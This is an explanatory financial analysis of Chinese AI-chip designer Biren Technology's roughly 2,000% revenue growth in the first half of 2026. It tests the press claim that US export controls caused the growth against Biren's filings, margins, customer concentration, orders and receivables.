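# Biren's 2,000% revenue growth in the first half of 2026: what happened and what explains it

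## Background: Biren, its products and the reported growth

Shanghai Biren Technology is a Chinese company that designs artificial intelligence (AI) chips. On 28 August 2026 it reported revenue of RMB1,235.5 million for January to June, about 21 times as much as in the same months of 2025 (an increase of 1,997.6%). The figure comes from Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange.

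Biren Technology's board had already forecast revenue of between RMB1,150 million and RMB1,300 million, a rise of 1,852% to 2,107%, in its *Profit Alert* (2026) on 16 August. The shares then gained almost 7% and closed at HK$38.98, according to Lee's *Biren profit alert*. The English-language trade press covered the results in September. Blackwood (2026) reviewed them on 9 September in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%*, written for Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm that follows graphics chips. The computer-hardware site Tom's Hardware drew on that article a day later and rounded the rise up to 2,000% in its headline.

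### The explanation in the press

The headline also attributed the growth to US export controls, which were reportedly helping Chinese chips because Nvidia and AMD, the two main American suppliers, had left the Chinese market. According to the article, Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*, Biren's sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025, once the controls had led Nvidia and other American companies to stop shipping AI chips to China.

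That explanation depends on several claims, any one of which could be false. The first is that American rules stopped the sales, though the Chinese government can also discourage purchases. The second is that buyers who went without Nvidia's chips turned to Chinese ones, and to Biren's in particular, although larger Chinese suppliers were competing for the same orders. The third is that a substantial part of Biren's new revenue came from that switch, though Chinese companies were also buying more computing power of every kind.

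Blackwood gave a slightly different explanation, "domestic substitution", meaning an industry-wide effort to replace Nvidia hardware as US restrictions tighten and China builds more data centres. Blackwood also put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for this type of chip at 97.6%, without saying which year the figure covers. That share is hard to reconcile with Nvidia having left the market, so either the figure describes an earlier period or the exit was less complete than the Tom's Hardware headline suggests. Blackwood added that the growth rate looks dramatic mainly because Biren started from close to zero.

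Journalists were using export controls to explain growth at Chinese chipmakers before Biren published its results. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) used this explanation for a 4,300% rise in revenue at Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Ray Wang, an analyst at the research company Futurum Group, told the magazine that Nvidia had the better hardware but basically could not sell it in China, which left a large gap in the market. In July 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) described the chipmakers Moore Threads and Hygon as racing to fill the same gap. This general account of the Chinese chip industry may also be right about Biren, but nobody had worked it out from Biren's figures.

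In its profit alert, Biren gave other reasons for the growth. It cited the growth of the AI industry, including greater use of AI for writing code and for long tasks that software carries out on its own. It also cited its own more mature software, wider recognition among customers and larger deployments. Biren acknowledged that low revenue in the first half of 2025 had amplified the growth rate, because most deliveries of its high-end products that year came in the second half. It did not list export controls among the reasons. Some of the Chinese press also emphasized demand. Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) linked the whole sector's growth to rising demand from the AI industry.

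The omission is weak evidence against the press explanation. If buyers could not get Nvidia's chips, Biren would see strong demand for its own. The company has also long presented itself as a domestic alternative. In Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, founder and chairman Zhang Wen described the company's mission with four Chinese slogans that stand for a homegrown chip, designed, manufactured and deployed in China. In *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, Chi (2026) quoted an economist who combined the two accounts, saying that Chinese firms were turning to domestic suppliers while their need for computing power was surging.

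### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The individual multiplications rarely depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do them side by side, much faster than a computer's central processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had a suitable structure, because drawing an image also means repeating one calculation for many points. A GPU designed for wider use is called a general-purpose GPU, or GPGPU. Wang and Fan (2022) explained in *Biren processor adds twist to chip tale* that a GPGPU takes on calculations the central processor would conventionally handle. Nvidia, AMD and Biren all sell accelerators of this kind.

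Customers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces an AI model from data. The computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the model's internal numbers slightly and repeat. Training a large model takes a cluster of many accelerators. They must exchange results constantly, so one slow connection or failed card can hold up the rest. Inference means running the finished model for users. A single answer takes little computation compared with training, but the total rises with the number of users and requests. Biren noted in its annual report that one call to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, may set off many rounds of inference.

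An AI accelerator needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. When a language model generates text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and its computing units sit idle whenever the data arrive late. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, directly beside the processor. A company that cannot buy enough HBM will struggle to sell accelerators for large models, even if its processors are good.

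Software largely determines how hard it is for a customer to change chip supplier. Programmers rarely write instructions for the chip directly. They use libraries and tools that translate their code, and Nvidia's set, CUDA, has been the usual choice for years. Lee counted this among the biggest hurdles for Chinese GPUs, since many customers have built their workflows around CUDA and would have to move them to other software if they left. This is also one reason to take the press explanation seriously, because customers have good reason to stay with Nvidia unless they lose access to its chips and have to switch.

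Biren owns no chip factory. Like Nvidia and AMD, it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, manufacture chips that other companies design. Other contractors connect the processor to its memory, package it and test it. Biren can fill an order only if all these suppliers have capacity. According to Jon Peddie Research, it uses only foundries, packaging plants, memory suppliers and board makers inside China.

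### Export controls and the Entity List

An export control is a rule that forbids companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The US government has placed such controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and some chip design software. Cha and Li (2026), in *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*, summarised its stated aim as keeping advanced technology from China's military. Some of the rules restrict particular products, whichever Chinese company wants to buy them. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* names restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, for example.

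The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a special licence. The department added 140 Chinese entities in December 2024 alone. The restrictions can also cover goods that factories outside the United States make with American technology, so a foreign foundry may need an American licence to serve a Chinese designer. Biren has been on the list since October 2023. When the company was preparing to list its shares, Tom's Hardware noted that this had limited its access to foreign technology and suppliers.

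Export controls thus both help and hurt Biren. Those on Nvidia's and AMD's chips weaken its competitors in China, while the Entity List makes its own chips harder to produce. The controls can explain Biren's growth only if weaker competition raised its sales more than the loss of suppliers reduced them.

### The company

Zhang Wen founded Biren in Shanghai in September 2019. He had been president of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for image recognition, since January 2018. Before that, he worked more in law and business than in engineering. After degrees from Harvard and Columbia, he worked as an attorney, then ran an LED chip maker and later an investment fund. The technical experience came from the people who joined him in early 2020. Zhou Hong, the chief technology officer, has designed GPUs for nearly thirty years, partly at Nvidia. Zhang Linglan, now chief operating officer, worked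 on GPUs at AMD from 2001 to 2015.

Wang and Fan reported that Biren presented its first chip, the BR100, on 9 August 2022 and said the chip could match those of the international giants. Biren began earning revenue from computing products in 2023, the year the United States put it on the Entity List.

Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, selling shares at HK$19.60 each, the top of its marketed range. The offering initially raised HK$5.58 billion, and retail investors applied for about 2,348 times the shares set aside for them, according to Reuters. A further allotment in February brought the total to about HK$6.2 billion after costs. Biren assigned 85% of this to research and development, split almost evenly between hardware and software. In July 2026 it sold 153 million new shares at HK$46.20 each, raising HK$7.04 billion after costs, and earmarked 60% of that for bringing its next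 generation of products to market.

The share price rose 76% on the first day of trading. Cha and Li attributed the enthusiasm to worldwide interest in AI and China's support for homegrown technology. They also counted Biren among the "Four Little Dragons", four young Chinese GPU companies that investors saw as contenders for the market share Nvidia was giving up. The other three are Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. Investors therefore expected growth for reasons close to the press explanation eight months before the results came out.

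### What Biren sells

Biren sells its accelerators under the name Bili. The range uses three chips, the BR106, BR110 and BR166, which cover training and inference in data centres as well as smaller "edge" computers near the place of use. The BR166 combines two BR106 processors in one package. Customers can buy the chips on cards that plug into an ordinary server, on modules for denser machines, in complete servers or as clusters. Biren said in its annual report that a national-level computing centre had installed a cluster of 2,048 of its GPUs with optical links, which carry data between the chips as light.

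Biren supplies its hardware with BIRENSUPA, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. BIRENSUPA includes the compilers and libraries that translate a programmer's code for the chip, and it supports PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used free software packages for building and running AI models. In its interim results, Biren said that more than a thousand models run on BIRENSUPA without further adaptation. The purpose is to make switching from Nvidia cheaper, although the number of supported models does not indicate how fast any of them will run.

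Biren's next-generation BR20X series had not yet reached production in mid-2026, so first-half revenue came from its older chips. Biren reports nearly all of that revenue under a single heading, "intelligent computing solutions", which covers everything from individual cards to clusters. The revenue figure therefore does not directly show how many chips the company sold.

### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

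The press attributes Biren's sales growth to the absence of other companies, but no single document covers both the sales and the absence. Readers can work out from Biren's accounts how much revenue grew and how much of the percentage is a base effect, meaning a high growth rate caused by an unusually low starting figure. The accounts don't show why customers bought. Information about who the customers were, what they had ordered beforehand and how much they have paid gives a better indication of their reasons, and also helps in judging whether the sales are likely to last.

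Official rules and statements from Nvidia and AMD are the best sources on whether the two companies had really left China and, if so, which government's actions caused it. The dates matter because a supplier's withdrawal cannot explain orders that Biren's customers had already placed. Market estimates are less firm, but they give an idea of how large the gap in supply was and how much of it Biren filled. A shortage of American chips should also have improved other Chinese chipmakers' results, so if Biren grew far more than they did, there must be a further cause. Performance figures and production capacity help show whether customers had good reason to choose Biren's chips and whether Biren could have delivered more than it did.

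## What the company's accounts show

Biren's interim results are unaudited. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the company's auditor, reviewed them instead. In a review, accountants question management and look for inconsistencies in the figures, but they test contracts, deliveries and bank records less thoroughly than in an audit. The Hong Kong exchange takes no responsibility for the accuracy of such filings. The figures for the whole of 2025 are more reliable, because PwC audited the accounts behind Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

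The growth figure depends far more on the 2025 revenue it is measured against than on small errors in the 2026 accounts. If a tenth of the revenue for January to June 2026 belonged to a later period, the increase would still be about 1,790%.

### How much revenue grew

Biren's revenue was RMB58.9 million in the first half of 2025 and RMB1,235.5 million in the first half of 2026. The difference is RMB1,176.6 million, and dividing it by the starting figure gives 19.976, or 1,997.6%. The 2,000% in the press is therefore a fair rounding. (A rise of 2,000% makes the new figure 21 times the old one, not 20 times.)

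Because Biren's revenue in the first half of 2025 was so small, modest sums change the growth rate a great deal. If Biren had delivered RMB60 million of its late-2025 orders before the end of June that year, its 2026 revenue would be the same but the growth rate would drop to 939%. Software sales also had a large effect on the rate, as Biren reported RMB65.2 million from software in the first half of 2026 and none a year earlier. That was only about 5% of revenue, but it exceeded the company's entire revenue in the first half of 2025 and accounts for 111 of the 1,998 percentage points of growth.

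Nor is this Biren's highest growth rate. Its revenue rose by more than 12,000% in 2023, from RMB0.5 million to RMB62.0 million.

A longer series of half-year results gives a better idea of what happened. Biren published figures for the full year 2025 and for its first half, so subtraction gives the second half. The 2024 split comes from *Shanghai Biren Technology Income Statement*, a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis that puts revenue for the twelve months to June 2025 at RMB356.4 million. Subtracting that from the combined revenue for 2024 and the first half of 2025 leaves RMB39.3 million for the first half of 2024. The same method works for gross profit, and so for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold.

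| Half-year | Revenue (RMB million) | Change on a year earlier | Change on the preceding half | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 39.3 | – | – | 71.0% |
| July–December 2024 | 297.5 | – | +657% | 50.9% |
| January–June 2025 | 58.9 | +50% | −80% | 31.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 975.7 | +228% | +1,556% | 55.2% |
| January–June 2026 | 1,235.5 | +1,998% | +27% | 42.7% |

Most of the revenue increase between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 came in the second half of 2025. Revenue in that half was RMB917 million higher than in the previous half, which is 78% of the total increase. Biren's annual results also report rapid revenue growth in the fourth quarter. Tom's Hardware therefore correctly dated the sharp rise in sales to the second half of 2025. Any explanation of Biren's growth has to account mainly for those months, and the earlier months when customers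 decided to buy, rather than for 2026.

Sales were also very uneven within each year. The first half brought in only 12% of annual revenue in 2024 and 6% in 2025. This is partly because Biren sells large clusters, and a single one can bring in more than all its other sales in a half-year. CMB International's *半导体:从比伦科技参观中汲取的启示*, a broker's note on a visit to the company, describes a September 2024 contract worth RMB180 million for a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in Nanjing. That is about three times Biren's revenue for the first half of 2025. If Biren booked the full amount before the end of 2024, the contract supplied about 60% of its revenue for the second half of that year.

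### Four ways to measure the growth

Depending on the comparison, the same accounts give growth of 1,998%, 520%, 139% or 27%.

The 1,998% figure compares revenue in January to June 2026 with the same months of 2025. Companies usually report growth this way because it removes regular seasonal differences. But Biren's revenue in the first half of 2025 was unusually low, 80% below the previous six months, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much the business as a whole grew.

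Twelve-month totals are better for that purpose because each contains one second half and one first half, so it matters much less whether Biren delivered a particular cluster in June or July. Biren's revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 was RMB2,211.3 million, up 520% from RMB356.4 million in the previous twelve months. The base effect exaggerated Biren's growth, but revenue still grew very fast.

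The 139% figure is how much Biren's revenue would have grown if its 2025 sales had been spread evenly over the year. Half of that year's revenue is RMB517.3 million, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 2.4 times as much. An average half of 2025 was in turn 8.8 times the actual first half, and multiplying the two factors gives the 21-fold rise in revenue. The larger factor, 8.8, comes entirely from how unevenly sales fell within 2025.

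The larger factor, the low first half of 2025, may reflect more than timing. If customers placed their orders early in 2025 and Biren delivered them late, timing explains the low sales and the 139% is the more sensible figure. But if most customers only decided to buy in the second half, demand was low in the first half and the rise that followed was real growth. Limited production may also have held sales back, but the evidence for this is weak. Biren completed volume production of its BR106 and BR166 chips in all their formats during 2025, according to the annual results, but it was already taking large orders for BR106 cards before then, as the contract for the Nanjing cluster dates from September 2024.

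The 27% compares the first half of 2026 with the second half of 2025, and is the best indication of whether sales were still rising. Revenue rose by RMB260 million, a smaller increase than the RMB917 million in the previous half. Lee used Biren's forecast to calculate growth of 18% to 33% on the preceding half, and concluded that shipments were "still accelerating". The half-year figures don't support that if "accelerating" means that each increase was larger than the last. They also measure revenue, which depends on prices and the mix of products as well as the number of chips shipped.

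However, 27% may understate how fast Biren's revenue is growing. In both earlier years, revenue was much lower in the first half than in the second, whereas in the first half of 2026 it was higher than in the second half of 2025. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, but if there is one, any growth between those two halves is a good result. Growth may also have sped up within the half, since the ages of customers' unpaid bills indicate that most of the revenue came after March.

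The 520% and 27% figures are the most useful for judging the press explanation. They show a large, lasting increase in sales that needs explaining, and the steepest part of that increase came before 2026.

### Why the gross margin matters

Biren's gross margin gives some information about its prices that revenue alone does not. If customers urgently needed chips and had no other supplier, Biren could have charged more per chip, and its margin should have held up or risen.

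Biren's direct costs, mostly tooling and the semiconductors it buys from its contractors, were RMB708.4 million in the first half of 2026. That left a gross profit of RMB527.1 million, a margin of 42.7%. The margin was 31.9% a year earlier, when cheap 106C cards pulled down the average. Biren attributed the improvement to sales of its cloud training products, the accelerators customers use in data centres to train AI models.

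Compared with the second half of 2025, however, the gross margin fell sharply. Gross profit was RMB557.0 million for all of 2025 and RMB18.8 million for the first half, which leaves RMB538.2 million for the second half, or 55.2% of revenue. In the first half of 2026, revenue was RMB260 million higher than in the previous six months, but gross profit was RMB11 million lower because direct costs rose by 62% while revenue rose by 27%. At a 55.2% margin, gross profit would have been about RMB154 million higher.

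Biren Technology compared the margin only with the first half of 2025 and gave no reason for the fall since December. Software sales should have raised the margin, because an extra copy of a program usually costs little to supply. If the software cost Biren nothing, the margin on everything else was only a little over 39%.

More expensive memory is one possible cause. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that memory prices rose steeply in the first half of the year. The Chinese memory maker CXMT reported a gross margin of 85%, up 71 percentage points from a year earlier. Its customers paid for that gain, and every AI accelerator needs memory. But Biren did not name memory as a problem, and prices for the kind it uses may have moved differently from the average. Biren also had inventory left over from 2025, some of which it may have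 bought at the earlier, lower prices.

The change could equally have come from who Biren's customers were and what they bought. Biren said it began volume deliveries to major internet companies in the first half of 2026. Such companies can usually negotiate lower prices because they buy in large quantities. Complete servers and clusters also contain many parts that Biren has to buy from others, and companies tend to earn less on reselling such parts than on chips they design themselves. Biren doesn't publish prices, costs or margins for individual products, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

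Biren's margin fell by 12.5 percentage points in half a year, which would be unusual if the departure of Nvidia and AMD had left customers with little choice but Biren, as a strong version of the press explanation holds. That explanation could still be right, since Biren's costs may have risen faster than it could raise its prices. Competition from other Chinese chipmakers could also have kept prices down, even with no American chips on sale. A shortage of Nvidia's products may have created the demand without giving Biren much power over prices.

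Earlier assessments of the margin relied on the annual average, which hid these swings. CMB International called the margin stable because it was 53.8% for 2025, only 0.63 percentage points higher than in 2024. Lee, who called gross margin a key test for the company, took the same figure as a sign that Biren had not relied too heavily on price cuts to win orders. Biren sold so little in the first half of 2025 that the period barely affects that average. The latest margin, 42.7%, makes Lee's conclusion less secure, although higher costs could also have reduced it.

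### What reduced the loss

Biren's loss fell from RMB1,600.5 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB377.2 million in the first half of 2026. The end of the company's redemption liabilities, which is unrelated to chip sales, accounted for RMB1,011 million (83%) of the RMB1,223 million improvement.

Before Biren listed its shares, its early investors had the right to make the company buy back their stakes in certain circumstances. Accounting rules treat such a right as a debt. As Biren became more valuable, the amount it might have to pay investors rose, and it had to record the increase as a finance cost, although no cash left the company. This cost reached RMB15.5 billion in 2025 and accounted for most of Biren's RMB16.5 billion loss that year, when its revenue was about RMB1 billion.

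The investors' rights ended when Biren listed on 2 January 2026. The company then moved the whole RMB28.5 billion liability into shareholders' equity and recorded no further cost of this kind in the first half of the year.

In the business review in its interim results, Biren Technology linked its smaller loss to growth in sales and gross profit, and to revenue growing faster than expenses. It mentioned the redemption liabilities only later, in the financial review. Its profit alert listed them last of four reasons, although they had the largest effect.

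Other measures leave this effect out. The operating loss excludes all finance costs, and the adjusted loss excludes changes in redemption liabilities, share-based pay and listing costs. In the table below, the figures for July to December 2025 are again the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| RMB million | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
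| Loss for the period | 1,600.5 | 14,892.5 | 377.2 |
| Operating loss | 592.3 | 449.5 | 396.3 |
| Adjusted loss | 551.6 | 322.2 | 337.2 |
| Research and development | 571.6 | 904.5 | 804.4 |

The operating loss shrank by RMB196 million, or about a third, in a year. Gross profit rose by RMB508 million, but Biren spent RMB233 million more on research and development. "Other gains" also became "other losses", a swing of RMB84 million that was mostly due to exchange rates.

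Biren recorded a foreign exchange loss of RMB164.9 million. Gains of RMB63.1 million on forward contracts, which fix an exchange rate in advance, reduced the net cost to about RMB102 million. The company attributed the loss to exchange-rate fluctuations without giving details. It had raised more than HK$6 billion from its listing and keeps its accounts in renminbi, so the most likely cause is that the Hong Kong dollars it held fell against the renminbi.

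Lee recommended the adjusted loss as a clearer guide to operations than the headline loss. It is clearer for the comparison with the first half of 2025, which shows a decrease of 38.9%. But the adjusted loss still includes exchange-rate effects, and it rose slightly from the preceding half, from RMB322 million to RMB337 million. Without those effects, it would have fallen from about RMB301 million to RMB235 million. The underlying business was therefore still improving in 2026, but by tens of millions of renminbi, far less than the RMB1.2 billion improvement in the headline figures.

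Research spending remains the main reason Biren loses money. In the first half of 2026 it was RMB804 million, equal to 65% of revenue and about one and a half times gross profit. A year earlier, it was almost ten times revenue. Biren attributed the increase over 2025 to work on new products and a larger research team. Much of the money therefore went into chips that it had not yet begun to sell.

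Research, sales and administration together cost RMB960 million in the half-year. At a gross margin of 42.7%, Biren would need about RMB2,250 million in revenue every six months to cover these costs, nearly twice its actual revenue. At the 55.2% margin of late 2025, it would need about RMB1,740 million. A lower margin therefore delays the point at which growing sales make the company profitable.

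Biren's growth also required more cash than its loss suggests. The company's announcement has no cash flow statement, but its balance sheet allows a rough estimate. Cash, deposits and similar assets rose by RMB3.3 billion between December and June. In that time the listing raised RMB5.6 billion after costs, and bank loans increased by RMB100 million. Without that money, these assets would have fallen by about RMB2.4 billion. That is several times the loss, mainly because customers had yet to pay for many deliveries and Biren had paid suppliers in advance.

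All the main results fell within the ranges that Biren had forecast twelve days earlier. Revenue was slightly above the middle of its range. The loss of RMB377.2 million was nearer the worse end of its range, which was RMB320 million to RMB400 million. So was the adjusted loss, which Biren had expected to be RMB290 million to RMB360 million. Biren made the forecast in mid-August for a period that had ended in June, so the match is little evidence that the company can predict its results. But neither PwC nor the board's audit committee had reviewed the figures behind the forecast, so the match does indicate that their later checks led to no large correction.

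### Biren's reasons for the growth

Biren Technology's profit alert named three causes of the growth: a low starting figure, demand from the AI industry, and the company's own commercial progress. It did not list export controls. The effect of the low starting figure can be measured from the accounts, as in the 139% comparison. The accounts do not show how much each of the other two contributed, because stronger demand and a more attractive product both lead to higher sales.

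Biren spent RMB27.0 million on sales staff and marketing in the first half of 2026, 1% less than a year earlier, although revenue grew 21-fold. A more aggressive sales campaign therefore cannot explain the growth. Buyers seem to have needed little persuading, or a few large contracts made up so much of the total that Biren did not need a bigger sales force. If buyers did need little persuading, a shortage of American chips could be the reason, but so, equally, could a general rush to build data centres.

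In the interim results, Biren Technology again emphasized demand and a broader range of customers. Two passages come closer to the press explanation. One refers to a "tightening global supply landscape", in which companies compete on product quality and the ability to manufacture and deliver. This could refer to restrictions on American accelerators. It could also refer to shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity, which would affect Biren as a buyer, and the passage goes on to discuss the company's own supply chain.

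The other passage describes work with several developers of large AI models. According to Biren, they moved whole workflows, from training to inference, to a domestic GPGPU platform and got results as accurate as on "industry incumbent products". The incumbent is probably Nvidia, since many Chinese customers had built their systems around its CUDA software. This is the most direct evidence in the accounts that buyers switched to Biren from an established supplier. Biren did not say how much revenue these customers generated or why they switched. They might have lost access to Nvidia's chips, found Biren's cheaper, or followed the government's encouragement to buy Chinese products.

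Biren also has reasons not to dwell on export controls. It was raising money, and investors would rather hear that customers chose its chips on merit than that they had no alternative. Growth that depended on American rules could also end if Washington changed them. The company's silence on the subject therefore doesn't show whether the controls helped it.

The accounts don't show whether customers wanted Biren's chips from the start or turned to them after failing to buy from Nvidia, because both kinds of order add to revenue in the same way.

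## Who bought, what was ordered and what has been paid

Most of Biren's revenue comes from a few customers, and they change from year to year. Five buyers that spent nothing with the company in 2024 account for most of the increase in sales in the second half of 2025.

### A few large customers, mostly new

Biren published customer figures up to June 2025 in its listing prospectus of 22 December 2025, and figures for the full year in its annual report.

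| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Customers | Share of largest | Share of five largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 62.0 | 12 | 85.7% | 98.1% |
| 2024 | 336.8 | 14 | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| January–June 2025 | 58.9 | 12 | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| All of 2025 | 1,034.6 | not given | 19.1% | 71.3% |

In 2023 one customer bought a cluster of servers with custom software. The other 11 customers spent about RMB0.8 million each on average. According to the prospectus, most buyers that year were small companies trying out the chips. Larger companies followed in 2024.

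Biren had no big project in the first half of 2025. Its largest customer spent only RMB19.6 million in those six months, about a ninth of the price of the Nanjing cluster that Biren had sold in September 2024. This largely explains why the base for the 2,000% figure was so low.

Five customers, which Biren Technology identifies only by letter, each accounted for more than a tenth of revenue in 2025. Their purchases were RMB197.6 million, RMB181.9 million, RMB125.4 million, RMB122.6 million and RMB110.8 million. None of them had bought anything in 2024. Together they spent RMB738.1 million, more than the entire increase in annual revenue, while sales to all other customers fell from RMB336.8 million to RMB296.5 million. The largest customer of 2024 accounted for less than a tenth of revenue in 2025, and the next two, which had spent RMB77 million between them in 2024, bought nothing.

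Nearly all of this new business came after June 2025. Biren's five largest customers in the first half of that year spent RMB57.7 million in total, so the five large buyers of 2025 can't have spent more than that before July. They must therefore have spent at least RMB680 million in the second half, or 70% of that half's revenue.

Explaining the sharpest part of Biren's growth therefore mainly means explaining why five organisations bought. They may have been Nvidia customers who could no longer get Nvidia's chips, as the press explanation implies. But a company that sells clusters would also see its main customers change often in normal times, because a computing centre that has just bought a thousand accelerators may not need more for a while. Some of the five may not use the chips themselves. Biren described its largest customers up to June 2025 as Chinese companies in information and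 communications technology, data centres and AI solutions, and information and communications technology companies often buy equipment to install for someone else.

Biren's directors stated in the annual report that, as far as they knew, no director and no shareholder with more than 5% of the company had an interest in any of its five largest customers.

Biren Technology did not disclose each customer's share of revenue in its results announcement for the first half of 2026. It said its customer base had broadened but did not give the number of customers, so it is unclear whether the large buyers of 2025 came back or new ones replaced them again.

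### Orders at the end of 2025

In the prospectus, Biren reported 24 outstanding binding orders worth RMB821.8 million. It also reported five framework sales agreements and 24 sales contracts, worth RMB1,240.7 million. Pandaily's *Biren Technology Begins IPO Today* (2025) dated the figures to 15 December 2025.

A binding order commits the customer to buy, while a framework agreement normally sets the terms for orders the customer may place later and is less certain to produce revenue. Biren's strategic cooperation agreements, for example, run for two to three years, and either side can end them by giving notice.

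SiliconANGLE (2025) reported about $300 million in pending and contracted orders, roughly the sum of the two amounts (RMB2,062.5 million). Adding them treats the framework agreements as being as firm as the orders. It might also count some business twice, since the number of binding orders and the number of sales contracts are both 24, although Biren presented the second amount as additional to the first.

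The binding orders equal 67% of the revenue Biren later reported for January to June 2026. If the order values include value-added tax (VAT), as Chinese contract prices usually do, the figure is 59%. Either way, at least a third of revenue in that half came from other contracts or from orders placed after mid-December.

The true share from the binding orders is probably lower, because Biren may have completed some of them before the new year. It books a sale only when the customer accepts the working system. A cluster installed but still in testing on 15 December could count as an outstanding order that day and as 2025 revenue if the customer accepted it by the end of the month. A rush of acceptances in late December is plausible, given the rapid growth in the fourth quarter. Other orders may have slipped beyond June 2026. In its annual report, Biren expected to finish its outstanding contracts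 within 2026, apart from software updates and extended warranties.

Customers may have committed to as much as two-thirds of first-half revenue by mid-December 2025. Later changes in American or Chinese rules cannot have prompted those orders, so events in 2026 can explain only part of the growth.

The buying decisions behind the 2025 surge are harder to date. According to the prospectus, a sale typically takes one to three months. A large cluster probably takes longer, and the customer then has to install and accept it. Buyers who accepted systems between October and December therefore probably ordered them around mid-year or in early autumn.

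Biren was preparing for much higher sales before that. It added RMB447.8 million to its inventories in the first half of 2025, slightly more than the direct cost of everything it sold in the second half (RMB437.5 million). Customers may have already told Biren what they intended to buy, in which case first-half sales were low partly because of timing. But a company on the Entity List has reason to stockpile components whenever it can get them, even without orders.

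### Who pays in advance

Customers competing for scarce chips often pay early to secure them. Biren said in its prospectus that it had been raising the proportion of advance payments, and the balance of these payments rose in 2025 from RMB1.6 million to RMB77.4 million. By June 2026 the balance had fallen to RMB68.7 million, although sales were higher than ever.

Biren's prepayments to suppliers for inventory and services more than tripled in six months, from RMB464.8 million to RMB1,534.0 million. The higher figure is about 22 times what Biren's customers had paid it in advance. Biren said the spending was meant to secure supplies and meet strong demand.

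The contrast suggests that the shortage gave Biren's suppliers more bargaining power than it gave Biren, which would also fit the fall in Biren's gross margin during the same months. Buyers may well have had trouble getting American chips, but most did not have to pay Biren up front for an alternative.

### When the sales took place

Customers owed Biren RMB1,116.9 million on 30 June 2026, equal to 90% of its revenue for the half-year. The company normally gives them 30 to 180 days to pay. It publishes the age of the unpaid bills, counted from the day it booked the sale.

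| Age of unpaid bills | 31 December 2025 (RMB million) | 30 June 2026 (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 521.2 | 982.4 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0 | 34.2 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 8.4 | 97.4 |
| 1 to 2 years | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Total | 532.3 | 1,116.9 |

Biren does not report quarterly sales, but they can be estimated from these ages. Customers owed RMB982.4 million for sales since the end of March. That includes VAT, which is 13% on most goods in China and is not counted as revenue. Without the tax, those sales correspond to revenue of about RMB869 million, or 70% of the half-year total. Second-quarter revenue may have been higher, since some customers may have bought after March and paid before July. First-quarter revenue was therefore at most about RMB366 million.

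The same calculation gives at least RMB461 million for the last quarter of 2025. Revenue therefore fell by at least a fifth in the first quarter of 2026, then more than doubled in the second. The 27% increase from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 doesn't show these swings because each half combines two quarters.

Part of this swing may be seasonal, as the Chinese New Year holiday falls in the first quarter. But swings like this are also to be expected when revenue depends on when a few customers accept large systems. If many buyers had been moving steadily from Nvidia to Biren, revenue would probably have been more even from quarter to quarter. The half-year total also depended on timing, since a good part of the revenue would have fallen in the second half if customers had taken a few weeks longer to test the systems they accepted in June.

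### How much customers have paid

In the 59 days to 28 August, customers paid RMB260.3 million of the June balance, or 23.3%. Biren Technology had collected 56.8% of the December balance in the 89 days to 30 March. At that average pace, it would have collected about 38% in 59 days, so customers paid a smaller share this time even allowing for the shorter period.

This doesn't necessarily mean they are in difficulty. A customer with 180 days to pay for a system it accepted in June has until December. Money also came in faster in absolute terms, at RMB4.4 million a day, up from RMB3.4 million in the spring.

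Still, customers had not yet paid for most of Biren's first-half sales when it announced them. Biren billed customers about RMB1.4 billion for the half-year, including VAT, and they had paid roughly RMB380 million of that by the end of June. By the day of the announcement they had paid at most 46%, which assumes that every payment in July and August was for a sale made in 2026.

The bills from late 2025 are a better test because customers have had longer to pay them. At the end of December, customers owed RMB521.2 million for sales in the previous three months and nothing for the three months before that. The RMB97.4 million in the "6 months to 1 year" row for June must therefore come from the last quarter of 2025. Customers had paid the other 81% of the RMB521.2 million by the end of June, which is good evidence that most of those sales were sound.

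The remaining 19% had by then been unpaid for longer than the longest normal credit period. Biren has set aside RMB15.7 million against all its unpaid bills, equal to about a sixth of this overdue amount. It holds no collateral but does not expect significant problems collecting what it is owed.

### Public and private buyers

Biren Technology listed its customers in 2025 as national-level computing centres, telecom operators, commercial data centres, developers of AI models, and other enterprises. For 2026, it listed "leading internet companies" first and added government customers. It did not say how much revenue came from each type. Pandaily's *Biren Technology Secures CSRC Filing for Hong Kong IPO* names as customers SenseTime, where Biren's founder was once president, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, but gives no amounts for them.

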